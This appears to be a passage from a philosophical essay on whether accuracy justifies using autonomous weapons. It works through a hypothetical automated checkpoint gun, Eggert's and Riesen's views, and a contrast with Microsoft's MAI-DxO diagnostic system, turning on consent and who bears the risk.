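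But some people's risk can rise even when the average risk falls. Suppose that 20 of the 900 harmless people are deaf. The soldiers shoot two of them, while the gun, which treats failure to stop as a sign of attack, shoots ten. Among the other 880, the soldiers shoot 43 and the gun shoots eight. The totals are still 45 and 18, but a deaf person's chance of being shot has risen from 10% to 50%. For deaf people, the gun resembles the policy that endangers a million people for the sake of the rest. On Simpson and Müller's reasoning, the army would have to correct this before using the gun, even though the gun would save 27 harmless people overall.

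The comparison with soldiers also assumes that soldiers would otherwise staff the checkpoint. If the army would never have risked its people there, a harmless traveller would have met no checkpoint at all without the machine.

### A stricter standard for machines

Riesen judges weapons by how well they follow the laws of war. Eggert (2022), in *Handle With Care*, argues that a weapon could obey those laws perfectly and still kill huge numbers of people wrongfully. The laws let soldiers on both sides kill enemy soldiers, and civilians as a side effect if the harm is proportionate. They therefore give a Russian soldier invading Ukraine the same permission as a Ukrainian defending it. But Eggert thinks no harm can be morally proportionate to an unjust aim.

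Eggert doesn't want to withdraw this permission from soldiers. They often can't tell whether their side is in the right, and some act under duress or believe lies, like the Russian soldiers who thought they were freeing Ukrainians from fascists. She thinks it would be unfair to forbid blameless people from defending their lives. It is also hard to think carefully on a battlefield, but none of these excuses applies to a robot.

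If Eggert is right, it isn't enough for autonomous weapons to comply with the law as well as soldiers do. She suggests that rules for these weapons should start from each person's right not to be harmed. The rules might allow the weapons to attack people only when those people have almost certainly lost that right.

One objection to asking what a weapon is permitted to do is that the law gives permissions to the people who use it, and the officer who switches on the gun may believe the same lies as any rifleman. Eggert replies that a law suited to human conduct may not suit automated conduct. Eggert's reply is more convincing for some excuses than for others. The officer isn't frightened when she switches the gun on, and she has days to think about where to put it, so she can't plead panic or haste. But she may be as mistaken as her soldiers about whether the war is just, and automation doesn't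 remove that excuse.

A stricter standard could also lead to more deaths, depending on what happens when a weapon fails it. Suppose regulators decided that fear would excuse 30 of the soldiers' 45 wrongful shootings, and so allowed the gun no more than 15. The gun shoots 18 harmless people, so it would fail. If the army then sent the soldiers back, they would shoot 45. Eggert takes no final position on a ban, so her argument does not commit her to this result. Her standard works better as a requirement for engineers to meet than as a reason to use soldiers who would shoot more harmless people.

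Eggert and Riesen come closest to agreeing on non-lethal weapons. Eggert suggests that states might ban machines from targeting people, or allow them to use only non-lethal force, such as sound waves. Riesen argues that soldiers can seldom use non-lethal force without great danger to themselves, whereas an army can accept losing a robot. He mentions John Canning's idea of a "dream machine" that would attack weapons instead of the people carrying them. If the gun could disable a bomb without killing anyone, much of the dispute about trustworthiness would disappear, because the first premise concerns decisions to kill. The gun would still have to disable the bomb before the bomber could set it off.

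### Why accuracy seems to count for more in medicine

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for physicians. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system coordinates a simulated panel of experts. It selects questions for the patient and tests to order, and revises its plans as the answers come in.

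EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the 304 hard cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The physicians could use textbooks and online references, and without those references they scored 22%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. Microsoft did not compare the system with teams of specialists, and simulated cases can't show whether patients would recover more often. The company plans to test the system with patients at a hospital in Boston.

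If the same gap appeared in hospitals, the system would correctly diagnose 47 more of every 100 patients with such difficult conditions. Few people would refuse it on the grounds that it could not feel guilty about a mistake. Even if Hatherley is right that patients can rely on such a system but not trust it, most would probably accept that in exchange for the right diagnosis. It is much less obvious that saving 37 lives at the checkpoint makes up for a system's inability to feel guilt.

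Consent is one possible explanation. A patient can agree to use the system, ask a human doctor for a second opinion, or refuse treatment, while the man with the camera has no say in what guards the road. But an unconscious patient cannot agree to anything, and doctors should still use the more accurate system to diagnose her. So consent isn't always necessary when the person at risk is also the one who benefits.

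Benefit to that person doesn't explain everything either. On Simpson and Müller's argument, harmless people at the checkpoint also benefit, because the gun is less likely than the soldiers to shoot them. They compare the gun to a dam, which might burst but leaves the villagers below safer than they were with natural floods. The comparison leaves out where the danger comes from. The army put the soldiers on the road, whereas nobody sent the flood and doctors didn't give the patient her disease. If a man who hits his neighbour five times a week offers to hit him only twice, the neighbour should prefer that but has little reason to be grateful. Reducing a danger that one has imposed on someone is a weaker justification than rescuing them from a danger that was already there.

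A change to the medical case supports this explanation. Suppose two patients need the last bed in intensive care, and an AI system predicts more accurately than doctors which of them the bed would save. Using the system would save more lives overall. But the patient who loses the bed gains nothing from the decision and may never have agreed to it, and his family may reasonably want a person to make the choice and explain it to them. Accuracy still matters a great deal, but it seems to settle this question less easily than it did for diagnosis. The contrast between medicine and war therefore seems to depend less on the field than on whether the person who bears the loss also gets the benefit.

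The two cases also involve different kinds of decision. After MAI-DxO names a disease, the patient and her doctors can order another test or choose a treatment, whereas the gun's decision kills someone at once. The closest medical equivalent would be a system that could turn off a patient's life support by itself, and a high accuracy score would probably reassure people much less about such a system.

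Surveys give only weak evidence that the public distinguishes trustworthiness from reliability as sharply as philosophers do. In both Bigman and Gray's medical experiment and Rosendorf and colleagues' drone experiment, most people chose the machine over a human once they could see that it made fewer mistakes. Participants in the two studies answered different questions, so the results can't show how sharply the public draws the distinction.

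An army could bring the checkpoint closer to the medical case by letting the people who use the road choose between soldiers and the gun. If it gave local villagers the error rates for both, including the rates for deaf people, and they freely voted for the gun, it would no longer be trading away their protection without their consent. Sparrow would still object that nobody takes responsibility for each death. The villagers also couldn't consent on behalf of a stranger with a camera who had never heard of the vote.
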